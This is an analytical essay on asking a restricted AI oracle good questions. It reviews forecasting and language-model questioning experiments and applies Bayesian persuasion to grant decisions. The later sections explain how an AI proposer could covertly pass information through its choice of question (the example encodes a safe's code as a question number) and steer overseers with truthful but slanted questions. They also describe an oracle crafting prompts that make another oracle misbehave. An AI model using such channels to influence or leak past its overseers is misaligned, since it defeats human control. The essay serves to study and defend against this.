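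A longer list helps more when success depends on rare breakthroughs. If one plan in a thousand is a breakthrough, a list of 32 has about a 3% chance of containing one and a list of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The oracle needs only ten bits to choose from the longer list, so most of the effort goes into writing the 1,000 plans. Armstrong's contest announcement describes a hypothetical choice among a million research projects, which would take 20 bits and many researchers.

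Some lists need no such effort. Wei Dai also proposed asking an oracle to find the most serious bug in a piece of software, with each answer giving a location in the code and a type of bug. For a program with a million lines and four possible types of bug, there are four million possible answers, or 22 bits, and nobody has to suspect any particular line beforehand. This works because a bug has a location that experts can inspect, whereas a research plan can only be specified by writing out its text.

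The officer could find out when her list is inadequate by adding the answer "none of these" with a fixed reward of, say, 0.9. If the reward for any other answer is the quality of the plan, the oracle will choose "none of these" whenever it expects no plan to score above 0.9. She would then know to write more plans, though not what to put in them.

### How informative people's questions are

Forecasters face a similar problem when they choose which smaller questions would help them answer a large one. A question is useful only if they can't already predict the answer and the answer would change their minds. Suppose the officer gives application 12 a 40% chance of success and thinks its pilot data are as likely to be sound as not. Learning that the data are sound would raise her estimate to 60%, and learning that they aren't would lower it to 20%, an average change of 20 percentage points.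 She could instead ask whether another laboratory has already secretly confirmed the main result. A yes would raise her estimate to 95%, but she considers it only 1% likely, so the average change is about one percentage point.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used a measure of this kind to test whether interviews with experts produce better questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The large question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate. The researchers turned these into 75 precise forecasting questions.

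Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would change their view of the risk. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. They expressed the value of each question as a percentage of the maximum possible. The five best from each group were:

| From interviews | Value | From platforms | Value |
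| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or movement | 3.55% | A long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers must disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Human-machine intelligence parity | 0.14% |
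| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten from the platforms. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those that would be settled between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

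The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because people on forecasting platforms usually don't choose questions to learn about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the small number of raters and the difficulty of such remote forecasts. The ratings also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually do. The researchers suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

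Still, a ninefold difference between two sets of questions that people wrote about the same subject suggests that writing good questions is a skill, or at least that it rewards deliberate effort. That effort included more than 20 interviews and drafting 75 questions, yet even the best question reached only about 6% of the maximum value.

A question's value also depended on who was asking. The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical about AI risk, learned most from questions about concrete harms. The experts, who were more worried, also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. McCaslin and colleagues consider this evidence weak because the groups were small. If it holds up, a list of questions that serves one reader very well could be much less useful to another, even with the same oracle.

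People may also keep their questions too simple for an oracle. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017) examines questions that people asked about hidden ships in a version of Battleship. The most informative questions were often long and odd. One example asks for the size of the red ship plus ten times the size of the blue one plus a hundred times the size of the purple one. The answer is a single number that reveals all three sizes. People generally preferred short questions. That is sensible when another person has to answer, but it loses information when a machine could do the arithmetic. They would lose less with a yes/no oracle, since no yes/no question can yield more than one bit on average.

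### Comparisons with questions written by machines

*$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes a test at the forecasting company Good Judgment, where Adler leads the question team. The company used a colleague's detailed prompt to ask ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about United Nations action, which Russia can veto in the Security Council. Gemini's questions assumed that exact casualty figures would be available. Claude set a 50% threshold for changes in sanctions without defining how to measure them, and Grok often wrote questions that nobody could settle until long after the fighting.

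These are mostly the same faults as in the failed contest entries, where nobody can grade the answers or the answers arrive too late. The ChatGPT questions fail for a different reason, which is that their answers are too easy to predict. However, Adler reports no scores and acknowledges that he writes questions for a living. He also expects the models to improve.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues got much better results in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) with a system that researches each question and discards most of its drafts. In the autumn of 2025, AI agents with web access wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other agents checked each question's quality, whether it was ambiguous, and whether anyone could determine the answer. Only 1,499 questions, about one in nine, remained after these checks and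 the removal of duplicates.

An expert later worked out the answers to 100 of the surviving questions by hand and found that three had to be annulled. In two cases the named source never published the necessary data, and in the third a US government shutdown interrupted data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a leading platform where people write the questions. Their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same. The two sets of questions also covered different subjects and periods, and FutureSearch, the company that built the system, ran the test.

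Outside forecasters who read 149 of the machine's questions accepted 75.2%. They called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting and 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Bosse and colleagues did not ask them to rate human-written questions in the same way, so these percentages have no human baseline. Checking each question took 13 minutes even with AI assistance, so having people check the whole set at that rate would take about 325 hours.

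A low annulment rate means that questions have clear answers, but those answers may not be worth knowing. Bosse and colleagues noticed that their system often asked whether a large institution would, within three months, do something it had announced, and the answer was almost always no.

A separate experiment on 500 of the questions came closer to measuring usefulness. An AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions about each, another model researched and forecast the answers, and a third used the results to make the final forecast. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The smaller questions helped in 94.4% of statistical resamples, just short of the usual 95% standard. Some of the gain may have come from the additional research, part of which took place two days later. The experiment also didn't test smaller questions written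 by people, so the foundation can't learn from it whether its programme officer would have chosen better ones.

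## Experiments on how much the questioner matters

The most direct way to measure the value of good questions is to keep the same answerer and change the questioner. Rinberg and colleagues did this with two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 language models, the small Haiku and the large Opus.

### Ten questions to a stronger model

Haiku first tries to solve a problem. It then writes ten yes/no questions about its solution, such as whether a particular step is right, and Opus answers each one. Haiku reads the answers and revises its solution. Opus acts as the oracle and supplies at most ten bits per problem, whereas its own written solutions averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, depending on the subject. Each problem gets a new list of questions, but the list is fixed because Haiku writes all ten before it sees any answers.

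Rinberg and colleagues used eight benchmarks, standard sets of problems with known answers. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and three others contain competition-style algebra, geometry and number theory. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four answer options. MBPP problems require writing short Python programs, AIME is an American mathematics contest, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. The recovery rate is the share of initially failed problems that Haiku gets right after the exchange.

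Writing ten questions makes Haiku check its own work, which could improve its results even if Opus's answers don't help. Rinberg and colleagues therefore compared three arrangements. In the first, Haiku asked and answered its own questions. In the second, Haiku asked the questions and Opus answered them. In the third, Opus did both. The table gives recovery rates, averaged over three runs, for problems that Haiku failed at first and a stronger model solved.

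| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
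| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

Across all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 107 when it answered its own questions, 118 when Opus answered them, and 141 when Opus also wrote them. Having Opus answer the questions added about 11 problems, and having Opus write them too added about 23 more. Most of those 23 came from MBPP and Humanity's Last Exam. On the easier benchmarks, self-checking accounted for most of the recovery, and on AIME, Haiku did best without help from Opus.

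Some of these samples are very small. A single number theory problem changes the score by eight percentage points, so the differences in that row mean little. The pattern also changes with the model. When Rinberg and colleagues replaced Haiku with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a stronger questioner raised recovery on MBPP only from 12.1% to 12.9%, but doubled it on AIME, from 6.8% to 13.7%.

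Opus's questions can reveal part of the solution, as can those of a proposer that already knows the safe's code. For example, "Should the function compare only values in the same row?" is a useful hint even before anyone answers it. Some of the 23 extra problems may therefore reflect what Opus knows about the problem rather than its skill at questioning.

### What produced the recoveries

In 31% of the recoveries, Opus had answered yes to every question, and Haiku changed its solution anyway. In another 37%, most answers were yes, but one or two exposed a mistake. For example, Haiku asked whether "10 times more than the fourth friend" meant adding ten times that friend's number, and Opus said no.

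The published transcripts include two recoveries in which Opus's corrections were wrong. In the first, Haiku has to add up a shopping bill with tax and asks whether the total of $16 is correct. Opus answers no, for the only time in that exchange, but $16 is correct, and Haiku gives it as its final answer. Rinberg and colleagues say the no revealed an arithmetic error.

The other transcript concerns an AIME problem about polynomials

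p(x) = x³ + ax² + bx + c

where a, b and c are whole numbers from −20 to 20. It asks how many of them take the same value at 2 and at exactly one other whole number m. Haiku asks whether c can be any of the 41 values, and Opus says no. In fact it can, because c adds the same amount to p(m) and p(2). The correct answer is 18 × 41 = 738, and Haiku reached it despite being told something false.

Haiku may sometimes correct a wrong answer simply by trying again, because its results on hard problems vary a lot between runs. Rinberg and colleagues classified problems by a single run of each model. When Haiku simply retried AIME problems that all three Claude models had solved (the third was the mid-sized Sonnet), it got 59% of them wrong. Presumably, retrying also turns some wrong answers into right ones by luck.

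The paper is also unclear about whether Opus could see the correct answer. The main text says that it could, while an appendix says that it relied on its own solution and reports separate runs with the correct answer supplied. The difference seems minor. Over all the problems that at least one model had failed, the average recovery rate with Opus answering was 25.8% in the main runs and 26.6% in the separate ones.

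### How the questions failed

Rinberg and colleagues found that Haiku's questions failed in two ways. Sometimes Haiku checked every step of a solution that was wrong from the start. On one algebra problem, it asked about its factorisation and signs, all of which Opus confirmed, but it never asked about the setup, which was wrong. At other times Haiku was too confused to ask anything useful. On programming problems, it asked whether to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function accepts) or reject a negative radius, when the bug was somewhere else.

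Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Haiku could have obtained almost every correct answer that Opus had by asking for its ten binary digits. It recovered 6.9% instead. On GPQA, two questions are enough to pick one of four options, but Rinberg and colleagues note that Haiku's questions did not refer to the options.

They suggest that competition mathematics resists the yes/no format. But yes/no questions can convey an answer through its binary digits, so the weakness more likely lies in the kind of question asked. In the experiment, Haiku asks about its solution strategy. This is sensible if the aim is to repair its reasoning, since asking for digits would only copy the result. But the officer with a yes/no oracle may care more about the result, and for her the choice between these two kinds of question could matter more than the choice between Haiku and Opus.

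### More questions and more rounds

When Rinberg and colleagues increased the number of questions of this kind from ten to a hundred, average recovery with Opus answering rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. It went up by 4.1 points on GSM8K and down by 2.4 on geometry. Even when Opus wrote the questions, the average gain was only 0.8 points. The 90 additional answers could in principle have supplied 90 more bits, but asking more questions doesn't help if none of them address the mistake.

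In the main runs, the questioner asked all ten questions at once. In an iterative version, Haiku asked five, revised its solution, and asked five more unless a judge model rated the solution at least 7 out of 10. With Opus answering, recovery fell on all eight benchmarks, and the average dropped from 26.6% to 22.0%.

The comparison is weak evidence against adaptive questioning because it changed several things at once. Opus had the correct answer in the batch runs but had to rely on its own solution in the iterative ones. The judge also stopped the exchange too early on algebra, where it approved 98.7% of solutions, nearly always after the first five questions. On AIME it rarely approved anything, and the extra questions did harm. Of the 41 problems that ran to the end, seven had been right at the start and only one of those was still right. Raising the threshold to 9 didn't improve recovery.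 The experiment mostly shows that a poor stopping rule can cancel out any benefit from a second round of questions.

### Proposing questions and choosing among them

Haiku always had a draft solution to ask about. In *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the questioner has the harder task of finding an idea it has not been given. For each of 200 papers from a 2026 machine learning conference, it sees only the research problem and has 100 questions to work out the paper's solution. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, reads the whole paper and answers yes, no or unknown. After every ten questions, the questioner writes its best guess, and three judge models rate from 1 to 10 how much of the real solution the guess contains.

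Human annotators agreed with 94% of Gemma's answers in a sample of 795, and only 1.1% of the answers confused yes with no. Because the answers were fairly reliable, differences in the results are easier to attribute to the questioners. Gao and colleagues tested six questioners, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and left out newer models that might have seen the papers in training.

The first 10 questions raised the scores by 1.3 to 3.2 points, and the next 20 by only 0.2 to 0.8. Over the remaining 70, three models gained almost nothing and two improved slowly. Only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily.

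To find out how much the opening matters, Gao and colleagues took the best and worst games that each of four models had played on each paper, cut them off after 30 questions, and had the same model continue each one three times. After 70 more questions, the better opening was still ahead on 73% to 79% of the papers, and the average gap had hardly changed.

GPT-5.4 may score higher than the weaker GPT-OSS-120B simply because it can generate more ideas. Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 papers by having each model list 30 possible solutions before the game. GPT-5.4 scored 2.54 points higher in the game across all 100 papers, and still scored 2.28 points higher on the 24 papers where both lists included the right idea.

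In the next experiment, four models each proposed a question at every turn, and one of them chose which to ask. The scores below are for 30 questions.

| Questions proposed by | Chosen by | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one per turn | no choice | 4.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, four per turn | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.57 |
| Four models, one each | chance | 4.43 |
| Four models, one each | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.20 |
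| Four models, one each | GPT-5.4 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.4, one per turn | no choice | 5.78 |

All three weaker models gained more than a point by choosing from the shared proposals, and the four choosers finished within 0.15 points of each other. Gao and colleagues conclude that weak models can recognise a good question but often can't produce one. GPT-OSS-120B picked GPT-5.4's question 34% of the time and its own 30%, so it wasn't simply copying the strongest model.

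The table supports only part of this conclusion. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.77 points by choosing among the same four proposals instead of drawing one at random. It gained 0.63 points when the four proposals came from four models instead of all from itself, so choosing helped at least as much as variety. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, also did worse as a chooser than on its own, although its own question was available at every turn. It could have expected to do better by always picking that question, with a score of about 5.78.

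Better questions and better ideas both helped. Gao and colleagues gave the questioner a survey of 20 to 42 known approaches to the problem. One version named the paper's core idea, and another replaced it with a plausible decoy. Nobody told the questioner whether the survey contained the answer. Naming the idea raised final scores by up to 1.25 points, and the weakest models tended to gain most. They typically asked about it within three to six questions.

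However, only someone who has read the paper can make sure the survey includes its idea. A programme officer who commissions a survey of a new field cannot do this, so the gain of 1.25 points is closer to the value of a perfect survey than to what she should expect.

Gao and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, to sort each game's questions into lines of inquiry. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 opened only about five lines per game and rarely left one after a no. In one game, DeepSeek learned that the solution used statistics of a network's weights, then asked dozens of questions to guess which statistic. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B opened almost 14 lines per game and was more likely to abandon one after a yes than after a no.

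The three stronger models opened seven or eight lines, and across all 1,200 games results were best at about eight. This is only a correlation, so forcing DeepSeek to open three more lines might not help. But a person reading a list of questions could notice that the questioner had opened too few lines, even without knowing the answer.

### Information per question in a known set

Researchers have also built systems in which a language model picks the question with the highest expected information, the one that should reduce the model's uncertainty most on average. Gao and colleagues point out that the target in such work usually comes from a small, known set, such as a list of objects or diagnoses. This makes the task much easier, because the questioner only has to divide the set.

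*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested how well recent models choose yes/no questions. The questioner sees N opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and has exactly log₂N questions to find the one that was secretly selected. With 1,024 paragraphs it gets ten questions, so every question has to split the remaining paragraphs in half. The answerer is the same model, but sees only the selected paragraph and the current question. Six models played 68 games each, with sets of 4 to 1,024 paragraphs.

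The share of yes answers to a model's first questions indicates how evenly those questions divide the set. A share of 50% corresponds to one bit of information per question.

| Model | Yes to first question | Bits | Games won of 68 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 1.00 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 0.98 | 55 |
| Grok 4.6 | 34% | 0.92 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 1.00 | 49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 0.99 | 45 |
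| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 0.76 | 28 |

Ten questions at 0.76 bits each supply 7.6 bits, which narrows 1,024 paragraphs to about five candidates. Claude Opus 5's first question was "Is the subject of the document an individual human being?" whether there were 16 or 1,024 paragraphs, though most of the paragraphs were not about an individual person.

Potash reports that bits per question was the strongest predictor of games won in the study, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation depends almost entirely on Claude Opus 5 and is about zero among the other five models. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a full bit per question but won fewer games than Grok 4.6.

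False answers also account for part of the low share of yes answers. Three judge models agreed that 34 of Claude Opus 5's answers were false, and 32 of those were "no". For example, it said that the subject of a paragraph about an actress was not a woman. Some of the questions may therefore have been better than the 22% suggests.

Potash used the judges to determine why models lost. In 52 of the five leading models' 84 losses, every answer was correct, but the questions did not distinguish the right paragraph from the one the model guessed. False answers caused another 30. By contrast, false answers caused 32 of Claude Opus 5's 40 losses. Models almost never named a paragraph that their own evidence had ruled out, so they were good at drawing conclusions from evidence but weaker at obtaining it.

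The five leaders won 95% of their games with four paragraphs and 55% with 1,024. Potash fits this decline with

P(win) = p^R

where R is the number of questions and p = 0.928 is the chance that a single question and its answer both go well. Taken literally, this gives 47% for ten questions, less than the observed 55%, because the fitted curve also includes a constant that the formula leaves out. But it is fair to say that each additional question multiplied the win rate by about 0.93.

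The formula assumes that mistakes in different rounds are independent. Potash reports a test of this assumption in the abstract but states in the main text that no test was done. The questions got only slightly worse in larger sets. The estimated chance that a question separated the target from the other remaining paragraphs was 97.4% with 16 paragraphs and 96.8% with 1,024. Most of the decline came from having more rounds in which a mistake could occur.

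A simple program could have asked nearly perfect questions in this game by sorting the titles alphabetically and halving the list each time. Potash's instructions neither suggested nor prohibited questions about spelling. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 used this approach in about a quarter of their questions in sets of 64 or more. Three of the other models never used it in 320 questions each.

As with the digits on AIME, the most effective policy here requires no knowledge of the subject, but the answerer must be able to compare titles letter by letter, which is sometimes difficult for language models.

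The table may make Potash's comparison between models look more certain than it is. Each set size had only one collection of paragraphs and at most eight targets. Potash developed the instructions in trial games with Claude Opus 5, which probably helped that model but may have affected the others unpredictably. Since each model answered its own questions, the totals also reflect skill at both asking and answering. Pairing all six questioners with the same answerer would better isolate skill at asking.

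### Questions that separate two solvers

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests questioning more directly by asking a model to write a mathematics problem that only one of two other models can solve. Before writing it, the questioner gives both solvers four trial problems and sees a summary of how each one answers. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves the final problem three times, and the problem counts only if all three answers agree. The questioner succeeds if exactly one solver gives that answer.

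The questioner can learn which solver is better only from problems that one solver gets right and the other gets wrong. The task is therefore close to asking a question whose answer nobody can predict, except that the questioner has to invent the question and judge its difficulty.

Pratt and colleagues ran each questioner ten times on each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 solvers. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 44.9% of sessions, Qwen3.5-27B in 37.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 37.2%, Qwen3.5-4B in 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 25.2%. The weaker questioners mostly failed by writing problems that were too easy. Questioners succeeded most often when one solver was much larger than the other, and least often when both were strong.

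These rates are hard to interpret because the questioner gets credit when exactly one solver succeeds, no matter which one. Suppose two equally good solvers each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem. Exactly one of them will solve it half the time, so a questioner that always wrote such problems would score 50%, more than any model in the study. Writing them consistently would take skill, but a different skill from finding out what one solver can do and the other can't. Repeating the final problem several times with each solver would help to show which skill a score reflects.

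Pratt and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to write such problems, using only solvers no better than itself and never rewarding it for its own correct answers. Its average score for solving problems rose slightly on most of the tests they tried, including from 54.2% to 57.2% on one set of 30 contest problems and from 43.9% to 44.9% on a set of 400, but fell from 68.1% to 67.4% on a third set.

They take this as support for the view that asking well requires the skills needed to answer. The gains are small, but they fit the results on MBPP and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model that knew more also asked more useful questions. If this holds generally, it is awkward for the foundation, which consults an oracle on subjects where its own staff know less.

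### Consultation without an answer key

Each of these experiments depends on having a standard for grading the result. Rinberg and colleagues have the benchmarks' solutions, Gao and colleagues have the published paper, Potash has the selected paragraph, and Pratt and colleagues have a problem with one stable answer. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method on creative writing, summaries or advice, where the correct yes or no is much less clear.

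Scoring against an answer key can also penalise a good questioner. In Gao and colleagues' game, if a model asks about a better solution than the one in the paper, the answerer says no because the paper doesn't use it, and the judges give the model a low score unless it abandons its idea. That is fair in a game about rediscovery, but a foundation that asks an oracle about a neglected disease would want to hear about the better idea.

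The questioner also starts each task with the problem already defined. The officer may ask excellent questions about which of her 32 applications will succeed but never ask whether the foundation should support this kind of research. A benchmark could count that omission as a mistake only if it included the larger question and an accepted answer to it.

She could test part of her own situation on old applications whose results the foundation already knows. A person, a fixed program and a language model would each question the same predictor, with the same number of yes/no answers, and the foundation would compare the projects they picked. The predictor must not have learned the results in training, and the foundation would need results for rejected projects as well as funded ones. The test would still cover only the kinds of success that somebody recorded.

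None of the four experiments includes an answerer that tries to mislead. The false answers in Potash's games and in the two Claude transcripts were apparently honest mistakes. In both transcripts, Haiku reached the right result because it didn't follow what Opus told it. A questioner that asked better questions and relied on the answers more consistently would probably score higher on all these tests, but a dishonest oracle could also mislead it more.

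## Questions proposed by an AI system

The programme officer could have an AI proposer write the questions, since it can search far more widely than she can. But each suggestion is also a message to her, and the board's limit on the oracle's answers doesn't apply to those suggestions.

### Questions that people might not think of

With the provability oracle, Bob's colleagues had to think up the theorems themselves. A good proposer would do this for them. The experiments with language models give this idea some support, since stronger models often wrote more useful questions for the same answerer.

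A comment added after *Contest* had closed explains why an AI system might notice what people miss. A new design flaw probably resembles an old one, but nobody can remember everything written about old flaws. The commenter would give the oracle a design for a safe AI and a huge collection of papers and forum posts. The oracle would highlight up to three paragraphs that together come closest to pinpointing the most serious flaw, and would label its hints from a fixed list that includes "this is just an analogy". Choosing three paragraphs from ten million would convey about 67 bits, even though people have already written every word of the result.

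In one contest entry, an oracle receives the design of a second oracle and must propose a question that makes it behave badly. The operators test the question on the second oracle in isolation, without having to read it, and give the first a reward of +1 if the question works and −1 if it doesn't. The foundation could use this method to look for faults in its predictor before relying on it. For her own decisions, though, the officer has to read the questions and act on the answers.

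### A question is also an output

The earlier limit on harm added up the chance of harm over every response in the officer's plan. With a proposer, she needs a planned response for each combination of question and answers:

P(harm) ≤ Σ_q Σₜ P(a(q, t) causes harm)

where q is the question that the proposer picks, t is the oracle's answer and a(q, t) is what she does next. Suppose each response has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. If she writes a single yes/no question herself, the sum has two terms and the total is at most two in a million. If the proposer picks the question from an approved pool of 1,000, the sum has 2,000 terms and the limit rises to 0.2%.

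A choice among M questions multiplies the limit by M, which is the same as adding log₂M bits of answers. For 1,000 questions, the choice adds about ten bits, so it can have as much influence as ten yes/no answers from the oracle. This is possible even if none of the questions is suspicious. If the officer had agreed to treat the question's number as the first three digits of the safe's code, the proposer could reveal the digits 483 by picking question 483, whatever that question was about.

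Repeated choices soon make the limit useless. If the proposer picks from the pool again after the first answer, there are 2,000² = 4 million combinations, and the sum of their risks can exceed 1. The sum can also exceed 1 if the proposer picks once among 1,000 approved lists of ten questions, because these allow 1,024,000 combinations.

When questions are free text, the limit stops being useful almost immediately. At the compression rates measured earlier, an ordinary question of 20 tokens carries about 60 bits, or roughly 10¹⁸ possible questions. To keep the total chance of harm below 0.1%, each response would need a chance of harm below about 4 in 10²², and nobody could establish that. The officer also can't plan her response to a question she has never seen, so the sum has no terms to estimate.

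A freely written question can influence its reader before the oracle answers. "Did the reviewer of application 7 disclose her payments from a rival laboratory?" might damage the reviewer's reputation even if the oracle answers yes. The forum post *first and last questions for gpt 5* suggests choosing a reader who is especially hard to influence, or having a less capable AI rephrase an output before anyone reads it. Rephrasing would remove a message hidden in the wording but would not change the question's subject, and a choice among 1,000 subjects still conveys about ten bits of information.

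One protection from the earlier calculation still applies. If every session must end with a grant to one of the 32 applicants, and the officer does nothing else in response to what she reads, the sum has at most 32 terms, however many questions the proposer could have written.

### Steering with truthful answers

A proposer can influence the officer's decision even if the oracle is perfectly honest and the officer is perfectly rational. Economists study this kind of influence as Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes an audience that reacts rationally and understands how the information was generated.

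*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the idea with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses how to investigate, including what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full result.

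If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a test that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. His best choice is a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it gives these results:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 30 | 30 | Convict |
| Negative | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

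A positive result leaves the judge with even odds that the defendant is guilty, so she convicts, and the prosecutor wins 60% of his cases. She knows he designed the test to produce convictions, but ignoring it wouldn't help her. She would then acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the test, she convicts 60 defendants instead of none and is still right in 70 cases, with 40 correct acquittals and 30 correct convictions.

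No test could get him more than 60%. The judge's estimate of guilt may go up or down after a result, but its average over all results must equal the 30% she started with. If she convicts with probability c and is at least 50% sure each time, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3. More generally,

c ≤ p/θ

where p is her initial estimate and θ is how sure she must be to convict. If she had to be 90% sure, the prosecutor could win at most a third of his cases.

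If application 12 has a 30% chance of success and the foundation's board funds any project with at least a 50% chance, the foundation is in the judge's position. A proposer that favours application 12 would avoid asking whether another laboratory will confirm the main result. It might instead suggest "Will the team announce a positive finding within three years?" Suppose every successful project would announce one, as would three in seven unsuccessful ones. The board funds the project if the truthful answer is yes, so asking the question gives the project a 60% chance of funding, compared with zero if nobody asks anything. The oracle's honesty has the same role here as the law that binds the prosecutor.

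### What the prosecutor example assumes

The exact tie in the example doesn't matter much. If the test is positive for 42% of innocent defendants instead of 43%, the judge is slightly more than 50% sure of guilt after a positive result, and the prosecutor still wins 59.4% of his cases.

The prosecutor needs to know what the judge believes beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know this and faces an experienced judge who does. An error can badly hurt his case. If he designs the test for an initial estimate of 30% but the judge's is really 25%, a positive result makes her only 44% sure of guilt, and she acquits everyone. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, considers people who start with different beliefs, which probably describes an officer and an AI proposer better than the shared 30% does.

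The prosecutor can do just as well when some reports aren't honest. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank issues its official report with some probability and otherwise issues whatever message a political leader chooses, and the firm that reads it can't tell which it got. Suppose the prosecutor's laboratory works similarly, and reports a positive result whenever he controls it. If he controls 10% of reports, he can make the official test a little stricter, so that the combined rate of false positives is still three in seven, and he still wins 60% of his cases. This works until he controls more than three-sevenths of the reports. Above that, the judge no longer trusts any positive result, and the prosecutor wins no cases.

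The prosecutor also chooses his test before he knows whether the defendant is guilty, whereas a proposer may already know what the oracle will say. Suppose it has ten questions to choose from, and a failing project would get a truthful yes to each with probability 3/7, independently of the others. Then 99.6% of failing projects would get at least one yes, and the proposer can pick that question. If the officer ignores how the question was chosen, she'll fund nearly every project. If she knows how the proposer chose, the yes should raise her estimate of the project's chance of success only from 30% to 30.1%, so she can avoid being misled only by nearly ignoring the answer.

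### Questions that the reader adds

The judge has to decide from the result she is given, but the officer may be able to ask another question. Suppose the officer adds one that every successful project and half of the failing ones would pass, independently of the proposer's question. Out of 100 projects like application 12, 30 successful and 30 failing ones pass the proposer's question. The officer's question removes 15 of the failing ones, so the foundation funds 45 projects instead of 60.

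If the proposer expects her question, it can choose a looser question that six in seven failing projects would pass, which leaves 60 failing projects. Her question rules out half of them, so the foundation again funds 60 projects, 30 that will fail and 30 that will succeed. She can prevent this by asking a better question. If only one failing project in five would pass it, the foundation can fund at most 44 projects, whatever the proposer asks. If she asks directly whether the project will succeed and the oracle knows the answer, the number falls to 30 and the proposer has no influence left.

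The steering therefore works only if the officer doesn't ask the obvious question. She might not ask it because she has used up her questions, or because she doesn't know the subject well enough to see that "announce a positive finding" doesn't always mean "succeed". An officer who doesn't know the subject is also the one who most needs a proposer.

She can also change how she reacts to answers. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor's advantage comes from the judge's all-or-nothing decision, since small changes in her estimate usually don't change the verdict. Suppose the foundation has $10 million for application 12. If it pays the full amount when the estimated probability of success is at least 50% and nothing otherwise, the proposer's question raises the expected grant from zero to $6 million. If it pays $10 million times the estimated probability, the expected grant is $3 million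 with or without the question, because the officer's estimates still average 30%. Many projects can't run on half their budget, but where partial funding is possible, it removes much of the incentive to choose misleading questions.

### What the proposer aims for

A proposer with no favourite application still needs some standard for a good question. The usual one is expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty about some unknown Y:

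gain(q) = H(Y) − Σₐ P(a) H(Y | a)

where H is entropy, a is a possible answer to question q, and H(Y | a) is the uncertainty that remains after that answer.

Let Y be whether application 12 succeeds. If the chance of success is 30%, Y has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Asking directly whether the application will succeed removes all uncertainty, so the gain is 0.88 bits. The question about announcing a positive finding has a 60% chance of a yes, which would leave even odds of success (1 bit). A no would remove all uncertainty. On average 0.6 bits remain, so the gain is 0.28 bits. A proposer with this aim would choose the direct question.

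Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) instead use the same quantity as a cost, so the person who designs a test pays in proportion to the expected reduction in uncertainty. The prosecutor's misleading test then costs about a third as much as an honest one, so charging for information would not make him more forthcoming.

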